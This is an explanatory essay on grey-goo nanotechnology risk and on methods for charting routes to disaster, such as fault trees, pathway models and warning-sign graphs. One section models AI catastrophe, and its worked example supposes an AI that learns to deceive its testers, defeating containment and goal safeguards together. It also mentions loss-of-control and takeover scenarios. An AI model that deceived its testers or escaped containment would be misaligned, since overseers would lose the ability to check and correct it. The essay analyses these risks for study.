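The comparison is useful because the early work on spaceflight was sound. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation that links a rocket's final speed to its exhaust speed and the share of its weight that is fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses. If the exhaust leaves at 3.5 km/s, the fuelled rocket has to weigh

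e^(9.4/3.5) ≈ 15

times as much as the empty one. That is difficult but possible, particularly for a rocket that drops its empty tanks on the way up. The first satellite flew 54 years later. Nobody could have got that date from the equation, or guessed that two nuclear powers would pay for the rockets.

Exploratory engineering is best at showing that something is possible. An engineer can pick a design that is easy to analyse, leave wide margins for error and ignore better designs that are harder to calculate. The result is a minimum estimate of what later engineers could do. It doesn't show that there is a practical way to build the machine, or that anyone would choose to. The method is much weaker at showing that machines couldn't cause a particular harm, because the proof would have to cover every design, including those nobody has thought of.

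The economist Robin Hanson makes a related distinction in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He thinks little in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) is likely to be very wrong, but he criticises several of the other books for going well beyond physical science.

### Grey goo and active shields

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) described assemblers, devices that would build things by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place. An assembler that could copy itself would be a replicator. Drexler imagined one floating in a bottle of chemicals and making a copy every 1,000 seconds. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, which allows 36 doublings, so the bottle would then contain

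2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion

replicators. He added that they would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, if the chemicals didn't run out first.

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) estimates that the smallest plausible replicator would contain about 70 million atoms. A population starting from one such machine would weigh a tonne after 19 hours and as much as the Earth after 39.

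But doubling alone proves very little. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes when they have ideal food, and at that rate one bacterium's descendants would also outweigh the Earth in under two days. They never get that far because they soon run out of food and other organisms eat them. Drexler's bottle example shows that materials limit growth, but it leaves out the energy replicators would need, the heat they would give off and the time they would take to spread.

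The fear, as with mirror bacteria, was that artificial replicators might escape the limits that hold ordinary bacteria back. Drexler warned that tough machines able to eat almost anything could turn the biosphere to dust within days, and that a simple laboratory accident might start the process. He called this "grey goo". He gave it only two paragraphs and a note, but it became the best-known idea in the book.

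Drexler proposed an immune system for the biosphere, which he called an "active shield". It would have to be in place before the first dangerous replicator appeared, but building it would take technology about as advanced as the replicator itself. Bostrom therefore wanted superintelligence to arrive first.

### Energy, materials and heat

Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to work out in a paper how fast grey goo could spread. The computer scientist Hal Finney had several concerns about the paper, but in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) he thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often lacked them.

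Living matter would be the best raw material for self-replicating machines, since it provides both carbon and fuel. Rock contains about a thousand times less carbon and almost no usable energy. Some elements would also run short. Early designs for nanomachines required so much sulphur that searching for it could slow copying as much as 41-fold, though a better design might need less.

Distance is a weaker obstacle. By Freitas's formula, machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres per second would take nearly four weeks to cover the Earth from a single release site, or about six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites.

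Heat is harder to get around. Freitas assumes that the machines would give off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they converted. All living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, so converting them would release 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates faster only if it gets warmer. With a surface about 4°C warmer, it would radiate roughly 10¹⁶ extra watts. At that temperature, getting rid of the heat would take

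5 × 10²³ J / 10¹⁶ W = 5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 19 months. Freitas rounds this to 20. Faster machines would make the planet hotter and reveal themselves sooner, and above 100°C they would boil the water in the organisms they were eating. His figures, in the table below, start from a simplified Earth with an average temperature of 8°C. The last column shows what would happen if the machines were a thousand times more efficient.

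| Average surface temperature | Time at 100 MJ per kg | Time at 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 47°C | 7 weeks | 1 hour |
| 100°C | 2 weeks | 20 minutes |

The conclusion depends on how efficient the machines are assumed to be. Two facts support Freitas's choice. Plants still spend about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon after billions of years of evolution, and nobody has a design that comes near 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. But Drexler thought 0.1 was possible in theory. The reassuring column therefore describes machines that people can foresee, while the alarming column assumes more efficient machines that physics may allow.

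The 19-month figure also looks too long for machines that live on biomass alone. Freitas calculates elsewhere in the paper that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat assumed here. At the same temperature, the machines could shed that heat in about four months. But he leaves out greenhouse gases, which would amplify the warming and make it easier to notice.

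Slow machines might give off too little heat to be noticed. They would still have to consume biomass faster than plants grew back, a rate Freitas puts at between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass a year. At those rates, they would take between 10 and 250 years to consume all of it. People would have to look for the machines directly by sampling soil, water and air.

### Three and a half hours' warning

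Freitas concludes that vigilant monitoring could detect every scenario he examined early enough for a defence, but his "gray dust" case casts doubt on this. Gray dust would consist of airborne replicators that ran on sunlight and took their carbon from the air, and it could cause harm by blocking the sun. He estimates that the smallest durable version could double about every half-hour. Starting from a single machine, the dust would block about 1% of sunlight after 1.85 days and all of it after 2 days, so people who first noticed it at 1% would have about three and a half hours to respond.

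Freitas suggests that improved dust monitors might detect the machines at a hundred-millionth of their final amount, rather than at 1%. The machines would need only 20 doublings to multiply a millionfold from the first level to the second, so the better monitors would add only about ten and a half hours of warning. These times ignore how long the dust would take to drift around the world, but an attacker could shorten that by using many release sites.

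He proposes defending against the dust by releasing non-replicating robots into the air, each carrying part of an extremely fine net. About 88 kg of them launched from each of a million sites could sweep the whole atmosphere in a day. Once the dust had blocked the sun, it would no longer grow exponentially, which would help the defenders catch up. Joy's objection to self-replicating shields wouldn't apply, but somebody would have to build 88,000 tonnes of the robots and store them around the world before an attack.

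Freitas thinks defenders would have other advantages too, because destroying a complex machine usually takes less effort than building one and attackers would have to hide while they multiplied. These advantages matter once the defenders know what they are looking for. In another of his scenarios, the machines multiply quietly, then stop copying themselves and start killing. At that point, he says, only defenses prepared in advance would still be fully effective. Freitas's heat calculation does not show that a shield would be as easy to build as the replicators it had to stop.

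### Would the chemistry work?

All of this assumes that someone can make an assembler. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that nobody could. He said an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to a finger and stay attached.

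Drexler replied in an open letter that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes, molecular machines in living cells, do precise chemistry without them. His assemblers would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms would stay attached to their neighbours.

Smalley then changed his argument. He wrote that enzymes work in water and so can't make silicon, steel or most of what modern industry depends on. If Drexler meant to do similar chemistry without water, he would have to explain how. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes at all, only conveyors and positioning devices under computer control. Smalley replied that a robot arm could push two molecules together but would usually get the wrong reaction. He thought the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

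Smalley's claim about water was weak, because chemists routinely carry out controlled reactions in other liquids and some enzymes work in them too. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004) quotes Drexler as saying that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim. Drexler co-founded the institute, so it is not a neutral source, but Smalley's supporters could have responded.

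His point about reliability was stronger. Suppose an assembler builds a replicator of 70 million atoms by placing them one at a time. To have an even chance of making a perfect copy, it could misplace only about one atom in 100 million. Drexler expected redundancy to let machines tolerate some errors, and he had calculated that well-chosen reactions could be as reliable as the switches in a computer, but he had no experiment to prove it. Some physicists also argued that rigid gears and arms may be a poor model for engineering at the molecular scale, because the machines in living cells are floppy and exploit the constant jostling of molecules.

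Smalley had to rule out every possible design to prove his case, and he did not come close. Drexler needed only one design that worked, but all he had were calculations. He asked for an independent scientific review, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council conducted something close to one. The committee found that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed that such systems might eventually achieve, and it recommended experiments.

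### Factories that don't need to forage

By then Drexler no longer thought of free-living replicators as the way to make things. He and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* in 2004. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) summarizes its message as saying that systems that don't replicate themselves are simpler and more efficient for molecular manufacturing. A machine that lived in the wild would have to find food, digest many kinds of it, survive the weather and carry instructions for copying itself. A manufacturer needs none of this and would do better with a fixed factory that takes in purified chemicals and stops when the supply stops.

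This makes accidental grey goo much less likely, because no sensible production line would involve building anything like it. Freitas had already written that replicators able to eat the biosphere would be very hard to design and highly unlikely to arise by accident. Neither argument rules out someone building such a replicator on purpose, and Phoenix and Drexler regarded deliberate misuse as the larger worry.

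Doubling remained part of Drexler's plan. He told Smalley that his desktop factories could build more factories. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the 1992 design was meant to make products of about a kilogram in about an hour. If each factory took a whole day to copy itself, one factory would become about a billion after 30 days, able to make a million tonnes of goods an hour. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, that would take about 28 terawatts, more than all the energy people now use. A state could copy factories very quickly, but it would soon have to wait for power stations. A one-gigawatt plant could support about 36 tonnes of products an hour, and other countries could see the plant from space.

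### Arms races and pre-emptive war

The physicist Mark Gubrud argued in 1997 that molecular manufacturing would make both arms races and crises less stable than nuclear weapons had. An arms race is unstable if each side always gains by building more, and a crisis is unstable if each side does better by striking first.

Much of the danger comes from the speed of copying. If two rivals' arsenals double every two years, a week's head start gives the leader an advantage of less than 1%. If they double every day, the same week gives it 128 times as many weapons. Either side may then want to attack first, the leader before its lead disappears and its rival before the gap becomes too large to close. Shortages of power and materials would slow the doubling, so the most dangerous period might be short. Such a race could begin with the argument Drexler himself made for research, when he told Smalley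 that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament.

In 2002, Bostrom imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a general assembler and that other laboratories would soon have their own. In this scenario, dangerous replicators were much easier to make than a shield against them, and designs for the replicators were already on the internet. He thought that responsible states would then have to restrict and monitor the technology everywhere until defences were ready. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he believed they should be prepared to use force against it, even pre-emptively.

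If every assumption in the scenario is true, the leaders seem to have no other option. But to know that the shield was the harder of the two to build, they would have to rely on the kind of forecast that Drexler and Smalley couldn't agree on. Their threat might also lead the other country to hurry, or to hide its laboratory. Bostrom called for readiness only as a last resort, and his scenario begins with a working assembler, so it doesn't justify an attack based on calculations alone.

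### Where the technology stands

As of late 2026, nobody has publicly demonstrated a general-purpose assembler, let alone one that can copy itself. But moving single atoms is no longer remarkable. In 1989, researchers at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2003, the year of Drexler and Smalley's exchange, a team in Osaka used only mechanical force from a microscope tip to remove single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back, a small example of what Smalley doubted. Physicists in Australia now place phosphorus atoms in silicon to make experimental quantum processors.

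The work closest to Drexler's plan is still at a very early stage, far from manufacturing. In 2025, researchers at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, described a way to remove hydrogen atoms one by one from a microscope tip, using specially designed molecules on a surface. The reactions are repeatable and controlled by position. But at one atom per second, assembling a replicator of 70 million atoms would take more than two years. Drexler's designs assumed arms that make a million placements a second.

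Chemists and biologists have made faster progress with softer materials. They can fold DNA into chosen shapes and design new proteins with AI, and the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three pioneers of molecular machines. Drexler told Smalley that such work could be the first step toward his proposed factories. So far it has mostly been useful for medicine and research, and it has many of the limits that Smalley expected of anything resembling biology.

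A Fourmilab review of one of Drexler's later books notes that he replaced the term "nanotechnology", which government programmes had applied to many other things, with "atomically precise manufacturing".

Forty years without an assembler doesn't prove that one is impossible, since Tsiolkovsky's rocket took longer. The slow pace is also an unreliable guide to the future, because only a few small groups have worked on the problem directly, and large teams of AI researchers might move much faster.

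### What the warnings got right

The physical reasoning has held up better than the forecasts. No known law of nature forbids assemblers, and bacteria show that small machines can copy themselves from simple materials. Freitas's main insight was that anything that converts living matter quickly must also give off a great deal of heat. This would apply to a replicator of any design, though the amount of heat would vary.

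The early warnings were least reliable about what people would build and when. Drexler's accident scenario depended on industry wanting omnivorous replicators, and within two decades he had concluded that it wouldn't. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly by likelihood, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Few people who work on these risks would choose that order now. He may yet prove right, but a government that followed his ranking would have spent the next twenty years preparing mainly for a technology that didn't arrive.

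The alarm did some harm, though how much is hard to establish. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, Hughes (2007) reports that Joy's essay brought these dangers to the attention of watchdog groups, one of which called for a moratorium on all nanotechnological research. In Britain, a member of an official working group complained in Physics World that remarks by the Prince of Wales had led to headlines about robots that would turn the planet into goo.

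The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) stressed an immediate need for research on how nanoparticles, which manufacturers were already using, affect health and the environment. The public had been arguing about self-replicating machines, a more exciting danger, but the report considered them too distant a prospect to concern regulators.

Nanotechnology in general was well funded, and the United States has spent more than $40 billion on its national programme since 2001. If the alarm harmed anyone, it was the people who wanted to build assemblers. Foresight Institute says Smalley dismissed the idea because he feared losing government funding, and Baum also reports that Smalley thought talk of dangers threatened public support. The New Atlantis (2004), an American magazine, found that politicians in Washington believed they were investing in Drexler's vision, while an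 industry advocate was calling it fantasy. Drexler blames the fear of grey goo for drawing attention away from research and from competition between states. That is plausible, but molecular manufacturing also had few experimental results, and programmes usually prefer to fund work that is already producing them.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* argues that blocking the research would have made the world more dangerous, because the ban would fail and responsible groups would fall behind on defences. Nobody has tested this, since governments neither banned molecular nanotechnology nor built a shield. Freitas himself proposed something much narrower than a ban on the field, an immediate moratorium on building non-biological replicators that forage for themselves, while computer simulations and safer designs continued. One safer design would copy itself only while it received instructions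 broadcast from outside. Manufacturers would still lose very little under such a moratorium, because they don't need foraging machines, and governments would find it easier to agree on before any company or army had one to protect.

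## Can routes to disaster be charted in advance?

The debate about grey goo concerned a danger that Drexler had already described. Some researchers want a more general tool, a map that would show where dangers lie, what would have to happen before each, and where people could still intervene. They have proposed four main kinds of map.

| Method | What it starts from | How people build it | What it produces | Main weakness |
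|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology map | Existing technologies | Work forwards, linking each technology to those it makes possible | A chart with the dangerous technologies marked | There are too many possibilities to chart |
| Fault tree | One defined disaster | Work backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it | Those combinations, and a probability if people can estimate the inputs | Nobody can be sure the tree is complete |
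| Pathway model | A source of harm | Follow one plausible sequence step by step | A list of places to intervene | Other sequences may be more likely |
| Warning-sign graph | Experts' views of what progress still requires | Link milestones and find those that many others depend on | A short list of milestones to watch | The warning may come too late |

### Looking into the urn

Bostrom's urn makes invention seem almost random. Ćirković objects that people could "look into the urn", find the black balls and leave them there. He wants a real version of the "tech tree" in strategy games, where a player must learn ironworking before making swords. His model is a database in Karl Schroeder's novel *Lady of Mazes*. A character can pick any invention in the database and see every other technology it requires.

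He argues that technology, unlike abstract science or art, is always mappable:

1. No branch of technology appears fully formed. Engineers develop, test and improve it in separate steps.
2. They can explain each step, usually in terms of technologies that they already have or nearly have.
3. People can therefore draw the steps and the links between them.

He would extend the map to machines nobody has built by using exploratory engineering, as Drexler did for nanotechnology.

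A map of routes to disaster has to work in advance, when some of the discoveries along them haven't been made. When Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he didn't know which element would sustain one. Chemists in Berlin found the evidence for uranium fission only in December 1938. A map drawn in 1933 could have included the chain reaction but not the element it required. People could still have used it to work out what kind of discovery to watch for, though not whether bombs would be hard to make.

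Bostrom wrote that giving up technologies "looks exceedingly unpromising" as a general policy. Ćirković replies that repairing a car looks just as unpromising to someone who knows nothing about its tens of thousands of parts. A good mechanic doesn't know every part in detail, but knows what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. The analogy shows that a useful map can leave out most of the detail. But mechanics work on a finished machine that other people designed, and they have seen it break down many times. Nobody has seen a technology destroy a civilisation, and most of the technologies in the tech tree haven't been invented yet.

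Ćirković points to multi-criteria ranking as a practical method. Assessors score each option on several criteria, weight the scores and combine them. In the "fuzzy" version, they can enter a vague judgement such as "fairly high" instead of an exact number. Suppose assessors give technology A 9 out of 10 for potential harm, 2 for ease of use and 3 for how soon it might arrive, and give technology B 5, 8 and 8. If the weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, B looks more dangerous, by 6.5 to 5.7, but if they are 70%, 20% and 10%, A looks more dangerous, by 7.0 to 5.9. The method makes the choice of weights visible, but assessors can't use it to work out which weights are right. The example Ćirković cites comes from the aerospace industry, where researchers used the method to match forecasting techniques to technologies, not to rank dangers.

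### Is the map too big to draw?

Ćirković considers the objection that the space of possible technologies is hopelessly complex. A technology that nobody has predicted probably has weak links to existing knowledge. The worst dangers might also come through social effects, such as advances in neurotechnology corrupting public debate, which are even harder to model.

Ćirković responds to sceptics that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Orville Wright said no flying machine would fly from New York to Paris, and in 1949 John von Neumann thought computers had nearly reached their limits. Ćirković concludes that the sceptics have to prove that a map of routes to disaster is impossible.

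This answer doesn't work very well. The examples show that confident sceptics can be wrong, but they also show that experts are bad at foreseeing technology, and the map would depend on their foresight. The examples include Orville Wright, and few people knew more about aircraft than he did. Ćirković's list also leaves out sceptics who were right, such as those who dismissed perpetual-motion machines. Even if nobody can prove a map impossible, a government deciding whether to rely on one needs evidence that the map would find the black balls.

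The number of possible combinations is also discouraging. With 1,000 existing technologies, there are about 166 million ways to combine three and 8 trillion ways to combine five. Most combinations would be useless, but somebody would have to rule them out. The mechanic's approach answers the objection better because it allows a partial map of only the areas around known dangers. Such a map could guide regulators, though it would not show that technologies outside it were safe.

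### Working backwards from a disaster

A fault tree avoids much of this complexity by starting from one disaster and working back to its possible causes. The first large-scale use of fault trees was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at an American nuclear power station (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026).

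A fault tree has the disaster, or "top event", at the top and its causes below, joined by logic gates. An AND gate means that every cause below it has to occur, and an OR gate means that one is enough. For instance, a hospital loses power if the mains fail AND its generator fails, and the generator fails if it has no fuel OR its starter is broken. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) calls the smallest combinations that cause the top event "minimal cut sets". The hospital has two: a mains failure with no fuel, and a mains failure with a broken starter.

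Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for AI. Their top event is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that grew from a "seed AI", a system able to make itself or its successors more intelligent. Six conditions all have to hold:

1. A superintelligence can arise in this way.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains enough power to dominate the world.
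4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nobody can deter it from causing a catastrophe.

Several of these conditions have branches of their own. People might create a seed AI by designing something new or by copying a human brain into a computer. Copying a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model, so an AND gate joins those three steps. Containment covers both limiting how far the AI improves itself and confining the finished superintelligence.

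The fourth condition has the most detail. Barrett and Baum consider three kinds of attempt to make the goals safe: mathematical proof before launch, training while the AI improves itself, and anything else. Each could fail because nobody tried it, the theory was wrong, someone implemented it badly, an adversary interfered, or for some other reason. Each failure could occur before or during self-improvement, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 in total.

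The tree also shows where people could intervene. Review boards could stop some seed AI projects, for example, and funding for safety research could reduce the chance of a failure in theory.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought that estimating them properly would take much more research. They were also unsure of the logic in places. They listed four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, but left open whether any one would be enough or all four would be necessary. If each measure had an independent 20% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure would be 0.16% in the first case and 59% in the second. Better estimates for the individual measures would be of little use until someone settled that question.

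### When safeguards fail together

A small example with invented probabilities shows how such a tree works. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a superintelligence can arise from a seed AI, and a 50% chance that people then create one. There is a 90% chance that it doesn't make its own goals safe, and a 90% chance that nobody can deter it. The probability that all four conditions hold is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 32%.

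The other two conditions are the failures of two safeguards, containment and human work on the AI's goals. Suppose each safeguard fails 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, both safeguards fail 4% of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is about 1.3%.

But both safeguards depend on people being able to test the AI. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it learns to deceive its testers, which defeats both safeguards at once. If it doesn't, each fails one time in nine, independently. Each safeguard still fails 20% of the time overall, but the chance that both fail is now

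0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 11%.

The last column adds a third safeguard that is just as reliable as the others and that deception would also defeat.

| How the safeguards fail | Chance that both fail | Risk of catastrophe | Risk with a third safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 4% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Sometimes together, through deception | 11% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Always together | 20% | 6.5% | 6.5% |

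Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal which row is correct, because each safeguard fails 20% of the time in every row. The best investment also depends on the row. If failures are independent, a third safeguard would cut the risk by four-fifths. If deception is the main problem, a third safeguard would hardly help, but halving the chance of deception would reduce the risk from 3.6% to 2.0%.

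Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume the quantities in them are independent, and they think this is rarely justified. For instance, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the connections is hard because there are so many. Ten quantities have 45 possible pairs, and the 30 failures in Barrett and Baum's fourth condition have 435.

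### Following one route from cause to harm

Fault trees suit disasters in which particular things break, but they are less suitable for harm that builds up while everything seems to be working. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) therefore considers two alternatives. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis examines who or what controls each part of a system and how their actions could become unsafe. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method examines how ordinary variation in people's work could create danger. For example, officials who approved an AI's recommendations a little faster each month might eventually stop checking them, without any identifiable moment of failure.

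A pathway model is simpler. Ze Shen Chin's 2025 paper, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, first describes each risk along seven dimensions:

- **Intent:** whether anyone means to cause the harm.
- **Competency:** whether the AI causes it by succeeding at something or by failing.
- **Entity:** whether people or AI systems act.
- **Polarity:** whether one agent is responsible or many interact.
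- **Linearity:** whether causes follow one another simply or feed back on each other.
- **Reach:** whether the harm spreads to outsiders.
- **Order:** whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

These labels help people choose remedies. Checking customers' identities may help against deliberate misuse but does little about accidents. Chin acknowledges that the labels are partly subjective. Gradual loss of control is "variable" in order in the paper's main discussion but "first-order" in its summary.

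Chin then traces each of six risks from a hazard to an event to a consequence. For gradual loss of control, Chin follows Kulveit and colleagues' account of disempowerment. The hazard is AI that can do many kinds of work, the event is that it displaces workers, and the consequence is that people lose their livelihoods and autonomy.

Each arrow in the diagram is a place to intervene. Chin thinks intervening at the first step would be difficult, because the ability that creates the danger is also what people want from AI. Most of the work would have to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

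Chin's historical comparison is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when a single large sale set off automated trading that erased almost $1 trillion from the American stock market. The crash is evidence that people can let algorithms into a system over many years and then suddenly lose control of it. But the market rebounded in less than half an hour, so the crash is not evidence that the loss would be permanent. Chin's analogue for a sudden AI takeover, the Chilean coup of 1973, has a similar limitation, because the dictatorship ended after 17 years.

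Chin doesn't estimate probabilities either, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes adding one to each step. If a cyberattack has five steps and attackers complete each one half the time, about 3% of attacks succeed (0.5⁵). If AI raised the success rate to 60% at every step, about 8% would succeed. Someone who tested only one step would see a modest improvement and could easily miss that successful attacks had become about 2.5 times as common.

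### Milestones as warning signs

People also need to know when they are getting close to a danger. Coal miners used to take canaries underground because poisonous gas affected the birds first. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose looking for similar early signs in AI research:

1. Choose an event to watch for, and ask experts what still stands in its way. Machine-learning researchers can describe the limits of their own methods, and psychologists can name human abilities that machines lack. Each limit becomes a milestone.
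2. Bring the experts together to draw a causal graph. An arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second possible.
3. Look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that every route to some important later milestone has to pass through. These are the canaries.

A milestone that unlocks six other abilities is a stronger warning than a milestone that unlocks just one, because it may be the start of rapid progress, even if it isn't impressive in itself.

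Cremer and Whittlestone applied the idea to AI that performs as well as an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They used interviews in which 25 experts had described the main limits of machine learning. The graph has three candidate canaries: the ability to represent the world in separate, reusable parts; flexible memory; and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as other people's intentions.

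This was an illustration, not a real test, because the two researchers drew the graph themselves instead of asking a group of experts. A canary is also useful only if people can recognise it when it happens. The researchers suggested that the first canary would underpin grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models have since become very good at both, but it is hard to say whether the canary came first, because there was no agreed test for it.

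The warning also has to come early enough for people to act on it. A miner who saw the canary collapse could leave at once, but if a milestone came three years before a dangerous system and a new law took five, the warning would be too late. Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that some canaries might lead to very rapid progress. They suggest setting a low threshold for what counts as a canary, because they would rather monitor some milestones unnecessarily than miss an important one. That is reasonable when the response is only closer monitoring. If each alarm stopped a research programme, false alarms would do much more harm, and people might start to ignore them.

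### The branches nobody drew

Every kind of map can leave out the route that leads to disaster. Barrett and Baum try to address this with catch-all branches, such as "other seed AI" and "other failure". In doing so they acknowledge that some causes are unknown, but somebody still has to estimate how likely those causes are, and people do this badly.

The best evidence comes from an experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, reported in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012). They showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each would be the cause. Other participants saw the same tree with several main branches missing, and should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". Students who saw the full tree put about 8% of failures in that category. With three branches removed, the figure should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only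 to 14%.

Experienced garage mechanics made the same mistake, though to a lesser degree. This is a problem for Ćirković's analogy, which used mechanics as an example of people with a good map. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully for missing branches. Unlike the people in these studies, experts on unprecedented disasters haven't seen the missing causes before.

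Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that many models of AI risk give lower bounds. This is true when a model leaves out a separate route to disaster, which belongs under an OR gate. But a model can also leave out a condition under an AND gate, such as the failure of a safeguard that nobody thought to include, and then it overestimates the risk. A fault tree can still help people compare remedies for the causes it contains. It is much weaker as proof that a technology is safe because, as with a flawed safety argument, most of the risk may lie outside the calculation.

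Using several methods helps if they miss different things. A survey of ways to estimate existential risks, which Beard and Hobson (2024) summarise in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, found no perfect method and recommended using a wider range of them, more openly and rigorously. Jackson and colleagues think models may be useful even when they produce different numbers, as long as they rank the possible remedies in the same order. But if every team leaves out the same branch, their agreement offers little reassurance.

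### What a published map gives away

A good map of dangerous technologies could also help attackers by showing them which inventions to pursue and what they would need first. A minimal cut set would give a saboteur the shortest list of things to break. Even a graph of warning signs could serve as a research plan. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that theirs might speed up AI progress by drawing attention to the most important problems, though they think the benefits of public debate are probably greater.

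The harm from charting a route to disaster depends on how much work remains after someone has the idea. Knowing that mirror bacteria would be dangerous doesn't bring an attacker much closer to making them, because nobody yet knows how. With Bostrom's hypothetical "easy nukes", the idea amounts to almost complete instructions. This is a problem for the plan to find black balls and leave them in the urn, since researchers might have to work out most of the instructions to be sure that a ball was black.

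A warning about a technology can also inspire people to develop it. Ćirković mentions that H. G. Wells predicted nuclear war in a 1914 novel, and that the book helped inspire Szilard's work on the chain reaction. Szilard took the danger seriously and in 1936 assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but other physicists discovered fission anyway.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, because outsiders can't find routes missing from a map they can't see, and the public can't debate warning signs that only officials know about. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which different groups see different amounts of detail. A public map might name the fields that need watching, while a small group of independent reviewers checks the specific routes. This would work best for dangers that are still hard to create. For something like easy nukes, even the public version might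 reveal too much.

### Have maps changed anything?

The nuclear industry provides the best evidence that routes to disaster can be charted in advance. The Reactor Safety Study concluded that small leaks and human error were a greater danger than the large pipe breaks that had most concerned regulators. In March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. This was the kind of accident the study had identified as the greater danger, although it had not predicted this particular one.

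The study did not prevent the accident, however. Two months earlier, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had withdrawn its endorsement of the study's summary after outside reviewers found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The reviewers had a good point about the numbers, but the study's map of possible routes to an accident was more useful than the numbers were. Regulators relied on such methods much more after the accident.

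Maps of the possible routes to a bomb also help guide nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a technical description of the steps from uranium ore to weapons material and the signs each step might leave. Analysts use it to trace how a particular country could obtain enough material for a bomb. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) describes this analysis as part of an effort to direct inspections to the areas of greatest risk. Estimates of how long a country would need for each route can be very uncertain, and it is hard to show that the analysis has stopped anyone from building a bomb.

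This is close to the technology map Ćirković wants, but it covers a technology that people already understand. There are only a few practical routes, and most need large facilities or unusual materials. The agency also drew up its description in the 1990s, about fifty years after the first bomb.

None of the AI catastrophe models described here has a documented success in predicting a disaster or changing a major decision, but governments are starting to ask for such models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers of the most advanced systems to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, though Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define that term.

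Nobody can check these models against past AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. People can test parts of the models, for example by comparing the predicted success rate for one step of a cyberattack with the rate in a controlled exercise. They can also vary the uncertain inputs to see whether the same remedy still ranks best. If it does, a developer has a reason to adopt that remedy even without knowing the total risk.

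## Can dangerous research be stopped in time?

Identifying a dangerous line of research helps only if everyone who could pursue it chooses not to. Scientists have tried to arrange this several times. In 1939 Leo Szilard tried to keep results on nuclear fission secret, and failed within three months. In 1974 biologists paused some kinds of genetic engineering for seven months, then resumed under new rules. The most complete recent attempt concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet.

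### Szilard's secret

After chemists in Berlin found evidence of fission in December 1938, physicists wanted to know whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. If it did, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. On 2 February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and suggested that physicists might have to keep the answer secret.

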